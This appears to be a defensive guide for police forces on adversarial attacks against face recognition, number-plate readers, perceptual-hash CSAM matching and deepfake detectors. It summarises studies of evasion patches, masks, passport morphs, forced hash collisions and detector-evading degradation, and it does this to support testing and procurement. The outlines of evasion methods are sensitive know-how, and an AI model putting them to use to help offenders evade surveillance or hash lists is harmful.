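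*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test, in which people wore a printed patch on part of the face. The researchers calculated the pattern using scores from ArcFace, a widely used research model. They then filmed ten people for 60 seconds each, indoors and outdoors, as they walked towards the camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63–72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the database of other faces. FaceNet, an older model that the researchers had not used to design the patch, got 92–99% of frames wrong.

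The study's comparison with cruder patches is just as useful to a police tester. On still pictures from one database, a plain grey rectangle defeated ArcFace 2% of the time, a patch showing part of a stranger's face 6%, and the calculated pattern 81%. Against FaceNet, the stranger's face worked 68% of the time and the calculated pattern 86%. A force with an old matcher may therefore be vulnerable to methods that need no calculation.

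The attack took roughly 10,000 queries, all of them to ArcFace, so a limit on queries to a force's own matcher would not have slowed it down. (A stolen copy of the force's model would make the rehearsal more accurate still.)

ArcFace and FaceNet are not finished police products. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a commercial face recognition camera without knowing its internal workings. Five volunteers each covered part of their face with a phone displaying a pattern calculated to prevent recognition. For each attack method, the team made five patterns per person and tried each one five times, giving 125 trials. The two versions of their own attack stopped the camera from recognising the person in 48% and 56% of trials, compared with 24–28% for three earlier attacks. A plain black or white screen, or a random pattern, did not work.

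The camera still detected a face during the successful attacks, so a fault log that recorded only missing faces would not have included them. But it was a door-entry camera, and its users stood in front of it. On a street, an officer would probably notice someone holding a phone up to their face while walking past a police van. Five volunteers are also too few to show how the result varies between people, however many times each repeats the trial.

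*Adversarial Camouflage* notes that physical attacks often need special fabrication, equipment or a pattern designed for one individual, and that calculated make-up has transferred poorly to real settings. An attack also has to keep working across the many frames a camera captures as somebody walks by, and ArcFace still correctly identified people wearing the patch in about a third of frames. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that testers should judge the whole surveillance pipeline and consider whether an attack persists over time, works across different sensors and uses an object someone could realistically wear.

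A force can run its own trial with the camera and threshold it uses in operations. Each volunteer walks the same route undisguised and then disguised, and the testers count alerts per walk instead of per frame. The trial needs many volunteers, because a system that recognises 30 out of 30 disguised people could still have a true miss rate of almost 10% at the 95% confidence level.

### Masks, photographs and screens

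In a presentation attack, a person shows the sensor a mask, photograph, screen or disguise instead of their ordinary face. Presentation-attack detection is software or hardware that looks for signs of this. Unlike face matching, it checks whether the face in front of the camera is real and unaltered, regardless of whose it is.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports the largest public test. NIST ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures and videos of nine types of attack, and on 21,000 genuine ones. All the algorithms checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. NIST withheld the descriptions of the attack types that most developers' algorithms detected poorly.

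The table gives the share of attacks in still pictures that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces.

| Attack | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges and hands visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
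| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

These are the most favourable figures in the test. The best algorithm differs from row to row, so a force would have to buy several products to get them all. Evasion, the attack that matters most on the street, was also consistently harder to detect. For type 4, an algorithm could reduce its misses to 1% only by wrongly flagging 19% of genuine faces.

The genuine faces were also easier than those on a street, because everyone in the pictures was cooperative, roughly centred and had a neutral expression. Protective masks counted as attacks, which makes sense at a passport desk, but on a street this would trigger alerts for people wearing masks for health reasons. A detector of this kind suits a police building's entrance or an online identity check far better than a live watchlist camera.

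The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested complete products: six active systems, which require the user to do something such as turn their head, and twelve passive ones, which do not. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that only one passive system, made by Paravision, met the department's limit for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of them, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia missed 3.3%, rejected 4.8% and took 23 seconds. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly above the limit for such rejections.

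Results varied even more in an earlier round of tests for the department. Four systems stopped every attack, while one missed 88% of screen and printout attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Error rates also varied by smartphone model. The claim "has liveness detection" on a data sheet is therefore close to worthless, and a buyer needs results for the exact product and camera.

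*Ghost Attack* (October 2026) described a low-cost physical attack, built from consumer electronics, that defeated several layers of defence at once. The researchers tested it on five open-source face recognition models, three presentation-attack detectors and four detectors of morphed faces. It had high success rates against the recognition models while also evading the detectors. This was a laboratory result on publicly available software, but a force still can't assume that an attacker would need a different method to beat each check. The supplier should test the checks together against the same attack.

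### Two faces in one passport photograph

A face morph blends pictures of two people so that both can match it. If one of them submits it with a passport application, the authorities issue a genuine passport that both can use. *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*, published by Biometric Update, reported cases that Slovenia's interior ministry presented in 2022. Several passengers on one flight in 2020 got through automatic passport gates with morphed passports, and an alert Polish border guard caught one. The travellers wanted refugee status in Canada and had paid €15,000–30,000 each.

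Better face matching hasn't solved the problem of morphs, which are photos that blend two people's faces. NIST measures an algorithm's vulnerability by the share of morphs that match both people, and its *FATE MORPH* page plots that share against the algorithm's miss rate, which is how often it fails to match two ordinary photos of the same person. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that NIST's Mei Ngan said in May 2026 that leading developers' miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all. A likely reason is that a good algorithm has to allow for ten years of ageing, and that tolerance also leads it to accept a picture that is half somebody else. NIST hopes that algorithms able to tell twins apart would handle morphs too.

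Detectors made specifically for morphs have improved more. A single-image detector looks for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, July 2020) found that such detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures. The exception was an algorithm from the University of Bologna, which missed 5% of morphs made with the university's own technique. By August 2025, according to NIST, the best detectors could find up to 100% of morphs from software they had trained on, but well below 40% of those from unfamiliar software.

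A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a second picture known to be genuine, such as one taken at the border. The best of these detectors found 72–90% of morphs, and their results varied less with the morphing software than those of single-image detectors. The 100% figure for single-image detection is therefore a poor reason to buy a single-image detector, because the offender chooses the software and police won't know in advance which it is.

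Printing a photograph and scanning it back in makes morphs harder to detect. In the 2020 test, most algorithms classified nearly all scanned pictures as morphs, including the genuine ones. The Bologna algorithm's miss rate on familiar types of morph rose by 49%. Countries that accept passport applications by post routinely scan photographs, so a test on clean digital files overstates how well a detector would work there.

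False alarms also limit the use of morph detectors. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an office that receives 10,000 genuine photographs a day has to investigate about 100 of them. NIST's ongoing comparison now uses a stricter rate of 0.3%, which would mean investigating about 30. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and checking afterwards whether the flagged cases were morphs.

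The risk for police is that a reference picture may be a morph. If the passport photograph used to put a wanted man on a watchlist blends his face with an accomplice's, he will get a lower match score than he should, and the accomplice may trigger alerts. A custody photograph avoids this because staff take it themselves. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, count such attended capture among the most effective defences.

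When only the passport photograph is available, a force can search it against a larger database. A genuine picture should return earlier pictures of one person with very high scores, while a morph may return two people with high but somewhat lower scores. If the traveller is present, an officer can take two new pictures and compare them with each other and with the passport. A strong match between the new pictures and an unusually weak one with the passport is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since ageing, injury and surgery have the same effect.

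### Number plates, people and weapons

A number-plate reader finds the plate in a picture, reads the characters and looks up the result. The lookup usually requires an exact match, so a single misread character can be enough to evade it. If a reader gets each character right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all seven characters of a standard British plate correctly about 93% of the time (0.99⁷). If dirt or tampering reduces its accuracy on one character to 50%, it reads the whole plate correctly about 47% of the time.

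If the force accepts number-plate matches with one wrong character, it makes more sense to do so only for a short list of serious cases and to have an officer look at the picture before anyone stops the car. Each plate on the list would also match more than 100 other possible registrations, some of them on the cars of innocent people.

More accurate reading doesn't help against a copied plate, because the system already reads the plate correctly. A force can instead check whether the registration exists, whether the make and colour match the vehicle record, and whether the same plate has appeared in two places too far apart for one car to have travelled between them in the time. Testers should include copied and obscured plates as well as any patterns calculated to cause misreadings, and confirm that the system records when it can't read a plate.

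Detectors of people and weapons mark regions of each frame that may contain the object and give each region a confidence score. An evader tries to lower that score below the reporting threshold. Early research typically tested printed patches against detectors using individual colour images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* describes a shift to attacks on tracking software, attacks that work in both visible and infrared light, wearable designs, and attacks that take effect only under certain conditions.

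Tracking software links detections from one frame to the next, so a system can keep following a person it briefly misses. Weapons are harder to track because they are small and may be visible for only a second. A missed frame is therefore more serious for a weapon detector than for a person detector, and a force shouldn't use test results for one to judge the other. Neither plate readers nor weapon detectors have a public test on the scale of NIST's face evaluations. A force that relies on either needs its own trial, with the number of missed passes as the main result. For weapon detectors, the trial should use volunteers carrying dummy weapons in ordinary clothes and bags.

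### What the defences cost

Adversarial training puts attacked pictures into the training data. At each step, a program searches for the change *d* that does the most damage within the size limit, then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered picture. In symbols, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + *d*, *y*) ]

where *L* measures the error and *y* is the right answer. The image classifier that Eykholt and colleagues trained on attacked pictures, in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, became harder to fool but made more mistakes on normal ones. A face system that paid a similar price would miss more undisguised people in order to find the few with calculated patterns. The benefit is also narrow. Training on faint pixel changes doesn't prepare a model for a wig.

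Certified robustness replaces trial and error with a proof. The commonest method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote of the model's answers. If the copies match a watchlist entry with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change smaller than

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. In practice the system has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.

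The guarantee holds against every attack within *R*, including attacks not yet invented, but *R* is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and 90% of copies matching, *R* is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a face picture, that is a change of less than half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A patch that covers 5% of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 has a size of about 21.7, nearly 70 times *R*, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

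Stronger noise extends the limit but blurs the details that separate one face from another, so ordinary accuracy falls. The voting also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 noisy copies per face, a camera that records 10,000 people a day has to run its model 10 million times, even if it uses only one frame of each person. Other methods certify a model against patches up to a given area, which is closer to what a street camera needs, but they don't cover changes such as wearing a cap or lowering the head.

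Presentation-attack detectors work better in combination. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the total outperformed the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation and most types of evasion. However, combining algorithms means licensing and running more software. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still picture. The attack in *Ghost Attack* evaded all three detectors it was tested against, and *Adversarial Camouflage* describes an earlier 3D-printed attack that could evade both recognition and anti-spoofing checks.

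When a system checks several video frames, the rule for combining the results can help or hinder an evader. Suppose a disguised man's score passes the match threshold in 35% of frames, independently in each frame. A system that alerts on any match in five frames would detect him 88% of the time, while one that requires at least three matches would detect him only 24% of the time.

SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from a research project on surveillance at airports and harbours, favours requiring a detection to persist over several frames. It presents the rule as protection against both false alarms and intruders who make themselves briefly invisible. The rule does suppress false alarms, but it also makes it easier for an intruder to avoid triggering an alarm, unless the system also uses tracking to bridge the gaps between detections. Alerting on any match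 can raise false alerts up to fivefold. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real gains and losses will both be smaller than such figures suggest.

SINTRA also describes a system at the Finnish port of Kemi that combines microphones and vibration sensors with two cameras looking at the same fence from different positions. If an intruder's clothing fools one camera, the vibration sensors may still detect movement of the fence. The design makes sense for a perimeter where nobody should be. In a shopping street, a vibration sensor can't tell which pedestrian is wanted, so police can use a second camera angle but little else from the design.

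Human review works best against false alerts. An officer who compares the two pictures can reject a wrong match before anyone stops the person. Review cannot catch a wanted person who never triggered an alert, because the reviewer has no picture to check. Officers at the scene may notice a rubber mask or a phone held against a face, as the Polish guard noticed something the gates had not detected, but only if the force has them watch the crowd as well as the screen.

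### Lowering the threshold to catch disguises

The easiest response to disguises is to lower the match threshold. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera each day, and ten of them are on a watchlist of 500. Suppose two of those ten wear disguises that lower their similarity scores by 0.20.

At a threshold of 0.60, the system finds 90% of undisguised wanted people and wrongly flags one in 200 people who are not wanted. We assume that false alerts rise tenfold each time the force lowers the threshold by 0.10. At 0.60, the system finds only 40% of disguised wanted people, the same share as it finds of undisguised ones at 0.80. The table gives daily averages.

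| Setting | Undisguised found (of 8) | Disguised found (of 2) | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.60 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 14% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 500 | 2% |
| Threshold 0.40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Threshold 0.60, two cameras | 7.9 | 1.3 | 100 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 finds about 1.2 more wanted people a day, roughly half of them disguised, and adds 450 false alerts. If an officer needs two minutes to check each alert, checking takes 17 hours a day instead of two. The force would have to lower the threshold to 0.40 to find disguised people as reliably as it once found undisguised ones, and half of all passers-by would then trigger an alert. Reviewers would also make more mistakes than usual with the extra matches, because a disguise that lowers the score probably also makes the person look less like their photograph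 to a human.

Adding the second camera works almost as well as using the 0.50 threshold, with a fifth of the false alerts. This assumes that the cameras fail independently, so that if each misses 60% of disguised people, 36% should get past both. The force can check this by sending its disguised volunteers past both cameras. If nearly 60% get past both, the disguises that work against one camera also work against the other, and the second camera needs a different height or angle before it is worth paying for.

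## Screening seized and reported media for known images and fakes

A force can run several checks on every file on a seized phone because the phone stays in the laboratory, whereas a wanted person may be in front of a street camera for only a few seconds. Software first compares the files with a list of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A classifier then sorts the unmatched pictures, and examiners test the most important files for signs of AI generation or alteration. A doorbell video from a member of the public usually goes straight to that last check.

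### Matching known images

An examiner can find exact copies with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different code, so this method misses a picture that a messaging app has recompressed. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's NeuralHash produces a perceptual hash. A neural network turns the picture into a vector of 128 numbers, much as a face matcher does with a face. The software then records a 1 or a 0 for each of 96 dividing planes, depending on which side of the plane the vector lies. Similar pictures have vectors that are close together and fall on the same side of most planes, so their 96-bit hashes are nearly the same.

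To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ and divides by the length:

δ = number of differing bits ÷ total number of bits

For example, 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two of their eight bits, so δ is 0.25. The software reports a match when δ is below a chosen threshold. Earlier research found that ordinary edits often change a hash by less than 0.1, while most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than 0.3. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) used these findings to set their own limits in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*.

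Checking pictures against a long list of hashes, like checking faces against a long watchlist, involves so many comparisons that even a tiny error rate produces some false matches. Checking 100,000 pictures against a million hashes takes 100 billion comparisons. If one in a billion produces a false match, the examiner gets 100 of them. Therefore, someone has to look at each match before the force treats the picture as CSAM.

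### Missed matches and false ones

Hash matching can miss an altered copy of a known picture, and it can flag a harmless picture that matches by accident or because someone designed it to.

Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as part of a plan to check pictures on customers' devices before they reached its iCloud storage service. Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac, which gave them white-box access. They hashed 20,580 pictures of dogs to stand in for a CSAM list, then tried to alter 10,000 unrelated pictures so that each had the same hash as one of the dog pictures. They succeeded with about 90%, and often the only visible changes were faint patches of colour. An attacker could use such pictures to frame somebody or overwhelm reviewers with false matches. The team also found that ordinary edits could prevent a match, and concluded that the technique was not ready for scanning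 people's devices. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) reports that people searching public collections also found accidental matches, in which different, unmodified pictures had the same hash. This can happen because the hash's bits depend on visual features, which unrelated pictures can share. If the 96 bits were independent and random, two pictures would match about once in 8 × 10²⁸ pairs.

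Madden and colleagues later tested NeuralHash alongside Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which more than 70 companies run, and Meta's PDQ, which is also widely used. Their attacker could see only the hash, had about 5,000 tries per picture and could make only small changes. An altered picture counted as missed if its hash differed from the original's by more than 0.3, and a forced match counted if its hash came within 0.1 of the target's. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on 100 ordinary photographs.

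| System | Hash length | Altered picture missed | Missed, with a tenth of the bits flipped at random | Match forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 bits | 92% | 27% | 0% |
| PDQ | 256 bits | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 96 bits | 28% | 2% | 0% |

Forcing a match was far harder than in 2021 because the attacker could no longer calculate gradients. Madden and colleagues call all three systems notably robust, but that is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA. The 1% for PDQ also depends on the limit on tries. An earlier attack that used up to eight million tries succeeded 73% of the time, and Meta has published PDQ's code, so a patient attacker can practise on their own computer. A force that sets its threshold well below 0.3 is likely to miss more altered images than the table shows, because a smaller change to the hash is enough to avoid a match.

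Randomly flipping bits in an image's hash makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error how to avoid a match, but it also makes genuine matches harder to detect. If the hashes of two copies of a picture differed in 5% of their bits, they would differ in about 14% after the software flipped a tenth of the bits in one of them. The force would have to raise its threshold and accept more false matches.

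A forced match does limited harm if an officer looks at the picture, because a dog is obviously not CSAM. A missed match is harder to notice. Running two different perceptual hashes helps because an alteration then has to defeat both. The classifier at the next stage may also catch a missed file, since it doesn't use the list. These were all laboratory tests on harmless pictures, so they provide little evidence of how often offenders alter their files this way.

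Researchers disagree about whether a thief could rebuild pictures from a stolen hash list. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports reconstructing pictures from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. Madden and colleagues recovered only vague faces from PhotoDNA, none of them recognisable, and failed with more varied pictures. Success may depend on how alike the pictures are, because a program that has learned what a portrait looks like can guess much of one. A force should guard the list in any case, since an offender who had it could check which of their own pictures police know.

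### Sorting pictures that match nothing

Lists of known images don't include new photographs or newly generated AI images, so investigators use CSAM classifiers to find them. The developer trains a classifier on labelled pictures, and it then scores each new picture by how likely it is to show abuse. Investigators view the highest-scoring pictures first, so they reach a possible victim sooner and don't have to look at everything.

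Independent tests of these classifiers are rare because few researchers can lawfully hold the material. The hashing tests used pictures of dogs and holiday-style photographs for the same reason. A buyer should ask for results from a body that can lawfully hold the material, with separate figures for AI-made pictures and for older teenagers, whom even people find hard to tell from young adults.

In an invented case, 200,000 pictures match no known image, and 100 of them show abuse. A classifier that finds 90% of abuse pictures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 2,089, of which 90 show abuse. Staff then view about 1% of the collection, and the ten missed pictures remain among nearly 198,000 that nobody has looked at. If staff view 1,000 of those at random and find no abuse, they can say with 95% confidence only that the abuse rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow nearly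 600 abuse pictures. Their time is better spent looking through the folders and dates around the flagged pictures.

A realistic AI-made picture of child abuse is illegal in the UK, so finding that a picture is AI-made doesn't clear the suspect. But it does affect whether officers look for a child. If a detector labels a genuine photograph as AI-made and nobody questions the result, officers may not look for a real victim. An AI-made picture can also show a real child, if someone made it by altering an ordinary photograph of them. Officers should therefore never exclude a picture from victim identification on the basis of a detector's result alone.

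### What deepfake detectors respond to

Image generators leave traces that detectors can use to identify fakes. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes how early detectors relied on repeating patterns, such as a faint checkerboard, that appear when a generator enlarges a small image step by step. Later detectors picked up traces of diffusion, in which a generator starts with random noise and gradually removes it. Many current detectors are large general-purpose image models that developers have trained further on genuine and fake pictures. Some also compare parts of a picture, because a swapped-in face may have different lighting or compression from the background.

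Video detectors either score individual frames and average the results (frame-based) or analyse how the picture changes between frames (temporal). Human analysts also check whether mouth movements match the speech. Audio detectors analyse the raw waveform or how its frequencies change over time.

A detector learns whatever separates the fakes from the genuine files in its training data, which may have little to do with forgery. If all the genuine videos came from one website, the detector may learn to recognize that website's compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts. A new generator leaves different traces, so a detector trained on older fakes can miss the new generator's output completely. Compression and resizing also remove fine detail, which often contains the traces. Someone who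 wants to hide a fake can degrade it on purpose or make the kind of calculated change that fools a face matcher.

### Results on realistic fakes

Many tests report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes on social media or sent to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, during 2024. The files came from 88 websites and covered 52 languages. Nine open-source detectors had AUC scores between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their developers had used. On the new files, none scored above 0.63, and the average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

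Commercial products did better, with the best correctly classifying 78% of videos, 89% of sound recordings and 82% of pictures. The picture detector's alerts were almost always correct, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The sound figure is probably too high, because the labels used to score the products were partly based on the products' own results. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

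For police, the kinds of errors detectors make matter more than their average accuracy. Open-source video detectors were 31% less accurate when only some of the faces were fake. Even after the researchers retrained them on part of the new collection, they were 35% less accurate on alterations outside the face, such as a changed object or place. A forger who wants to mislead an investigation may only need to replace one face or add a knife in genuine footage of a fight. Background music made retrained sound detectors miss far more fakes. Chandra and colleagues also left out files that a detector couldn't process. A police force can't ignore such files and should log them as untested.

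The clearest evidence on degraded sound comes from *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025). Twelve teams submitted detectors without seeing the test recordings. These came from 13 speech generators and 21 genuine sources, including phone calls, old radio and digitised cassettes. The best team's detector caught 79% of unaltered fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine recordings. When the organisers compressed or otherwise processed the fakes, it caught 67%. When they disguised the fakes with background noise, echo or re-recording, it caught 39% and wrongly flagged 8% of genuine recordings.

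A recording can go through much the same treatment without anyone intending to disguise it, such as when a victim plays a threatening voicemail on speaker and films it with another phone. But the organisers did not alter the genuine recordings, so the test can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag a genuine voicemail that someone had re-recorded.

Detectors do worse on fakes from newer video generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) matched 271 genuine clips of people speaking with 2,420 fakes from seven recent generators. Each clip was five seconds long and silent. Of the nine detectors tested, the best reached an AUC of 0.70, and one fell from 0.94 on an earlier collection to 0.50, no better than guessing. On some generators, detectors did much worse than guessing, tending to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

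People did little better, with an estimated 118 student volunteers recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the genuine clips. They spotted only 25% of one generator's fakes, about the same as the share of genuine clips they wrongly called fake, so these fakes looked as real to them as the genuine clips. Three of the detectors scored around 0.8 on that generator. An examiner and a detector can therefore catch different fakes, so it makes sense to use both.

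Shykula and colleagues tested no commercial products, and all nine detectors had been trained on face manipulations from a collection published in 2019, so the results show how detectors perform without updates. Retraining the best one on clips from a single new generator raised its average score from 0.76 to 0.82. Its score rose to 0.93 or more on three commercial generators that were not in its training data, but stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth. Retraining it on a different generator's clips instead lowered the average. A supplier's promise of regular updates is useful, but the force needs to retest the detector after each one.

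Detectors built to cope with damaged pictures do considerably better. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams detected altered faces in pictures with noise, blur, compression and overlays. On a private set of 1,000 pictures, the winner scored 0.917 and the seventh-placed team 0.762. The best entries combined large image models with training on damaged pictures. The contest covered only altered faces, not fully generated pictures. It also ranked entries by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Police have to choose a threshold to use a detector, and a bad choice can produce many false alerts even if the detector has a high AUC.

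Gushchin and colleagues ran a related but broader contest, with 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration. One entry used two models with 14 billion parameters in total and processed 2.21 pictures a second on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, checking a phone with 100,000 pictures would take more than 12 hours, so a force may have to reserve its best detector for important files.

Evidence on commercial products is thinner. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several on political deepfakes, and one from the company Incode was right 91% of the time with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. That is the best published result here for a finished product, but political clips are a narrow sample. *VendorBench-100* (2026) compares 36 models, including commercial services, on 100 deliberately difficult pictures. Only 21 are genuine, so one mistake on a genuine picture changes the false-alarm rate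 by almost five percentage points. Buyers can use the test to compare products, but not to establish how often any of them would wrongly flag a genuine exhibit.

Government trials should eventually fill this gap. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, from February 2026, describes a four-day challenge that Microsoft hosted for more than 350 people, including some from INTERPOL. Teams had to pick out genuine, fake and partly altered media in scenarios such as identifying victims and investigating organised crime. The announcement gave no detection rates. The Home Office and its partners are also testing products against impersonation, fraud and sexual images, and the UK government says the results will set standards for industry. In the United States, NIST's *GenAI* programme is building a forensic test from pictures of invented people. It alters the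 pictures to mislead detectors but keeps them realistic. PoliceAI has promised forces detection tools through its Threat Hub. If the tools arrive before the trial results, each force will need to test them on its own kinds of file.

### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record describes where a file came from and how it has been changed. Under C2PA, an open industry standard, a camera or editing program calculates a cryptographic hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. The scene in a signed photo can still be fake, because someone can point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake image. Many apps discard the record when they recompress a picture, so most files that reach police don't have one.

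Developers can build a generator to watermark its output with a hidden pattern that a matching detector can find later. Finding the watermark is strong evidence that the generator made or edited the file, although someone might copy a watermark onto genuine footage to discredit it. The lack of a watermark is little evidence that a file is genuine, because an offender can use an open-weight model and turn the watermark off, or damage the pattern afterwards. Gushchin and colleagues included watermark-erasing attacks among their alterations. NIST scheduled a challenge for October 2026 to test how well developers can embed and detect watermarks.

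An examiner should first check a file for provenance records and watermarks, which takes seconds. Few files carry them, but when present they are more reliable than detectors, which work on any file but are often wrong. The National's *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect* (2026) covers a study in which the force stresses the need to verify a file's origin and integrity as well as its authenticity. When a file has no signed record, police have to establish its origin through ordinary investigation, by finding the phone that recorded it, the account that first posted it, or a second camera that recorded the same event.

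### What an alert is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files, which is better than most of the results above. A force runs it on 10,000 videos from the public, 2% of which are fake. The detector flags 180 of the 200 fakes and 490 of the 9,800 genuine videos, so only 180 of the 670 flagged videos, about 27%, are fake.

In general, if *d* is the share of fakes the detector catches, *f* the share of genuine files it wrongly flags and *p* the share of files that are fake, then

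share of alerts that are right = *d* × *p* ÷ [*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

The same detector gives very different results depending on where the force uses it. The shares of fakes in this table are invented.

| Files tested | Share that are fake | Alerts that are right | Unflagged files that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every video from the public | 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Videos whose authenticity someone disputes | 20% | 82% | 2.6% |
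| Videos with other signs of fakery | 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

An alert multiplies the odds that a file is fake by *d* ÷ *f*, here 18. If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the file, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability that the file is fake rises from 27% to 87%. But two detectors trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. A witness who saw the event, or the original file on the phone that recorded it, is much more likely to provide independent evidence.

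The best detector in the SAFE test caught 39% of fakes in disguised audio and wrongly flagged 8% of genuine recordings. If 2% of recordings were fake, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. A clear result would be even weaker evidence than an alert. If an examiner initially put the chance of a fake at 50%, a clear result would lower it only to 40%.

A force that runs a detector for fakes on all seized and reported media should use the results only to decide what to examine next. No one should reject a victim's video, or accuse the victim of faking it, because of a single alert.

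### Authenticity in court

Courts had to decide whether recordings were genuine long before deepfakes. In England and Wales, the judge decides whether there is enough evidence of authenticity to put a recording before the jury, and the jury decides how far to rely on it. In US federal courts, the side offering a recording needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. That evidence usually comes from people, such as the witness who filmed the event, the shopkeeper who runs the CCTV or the officer who copied the file. An expert's account of a detector result can support these people's evidence but is a poor substitute for it.

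Suspects can now claim that a genuine recording is fake, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. Two men on trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol suggested that AI might have produced or altered footage of them, but the courts convicted both. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash declined to confirm that recorded remarks by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that famous people are often the subjects of deepfakes. The Californian judge rejected the argument because it would have let any public figure disown recorded remarks.

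Those claims failed partly because they were vague. A stronger claim would include what someone altered, when, and how they got access to the file. Investigators can prepare for such a claim by seizing the original device as well as a forwarded copy, collecting footage from other cameras and checking phone location data. They should do this early, since a shop may record over its CCTV within weeks. Some specific claims will be true, so investigators also have to take them seriously.

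Police handling can come under suspicion too. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reports that a Derbyshire officer is under investigation over such an allegation and no longer has frontline duties. The allegation is unproven, but it gives defence lawyers a reason to ask who could have changed a file after it reached the police. For each disputed file, the examiner should record:

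- who supplied it, when, from which device or account, and whether it is the original or a copy;
- its cryptographic hash on arrival, everyone who has handled it since, and any conversion or enhancement;
- any signed provenance record or watermark, and the result if the examiner looked and found none;
- for a CSAM match, the hashing system, the distance, the version of the list and who viewed the picture;
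- for each detector, its name, version, threshold and raw score, including the detectors that found nothing or couldn't process the file;
- the file's length, language, compression and any re-recording, together with the detector's error rates on similar files.

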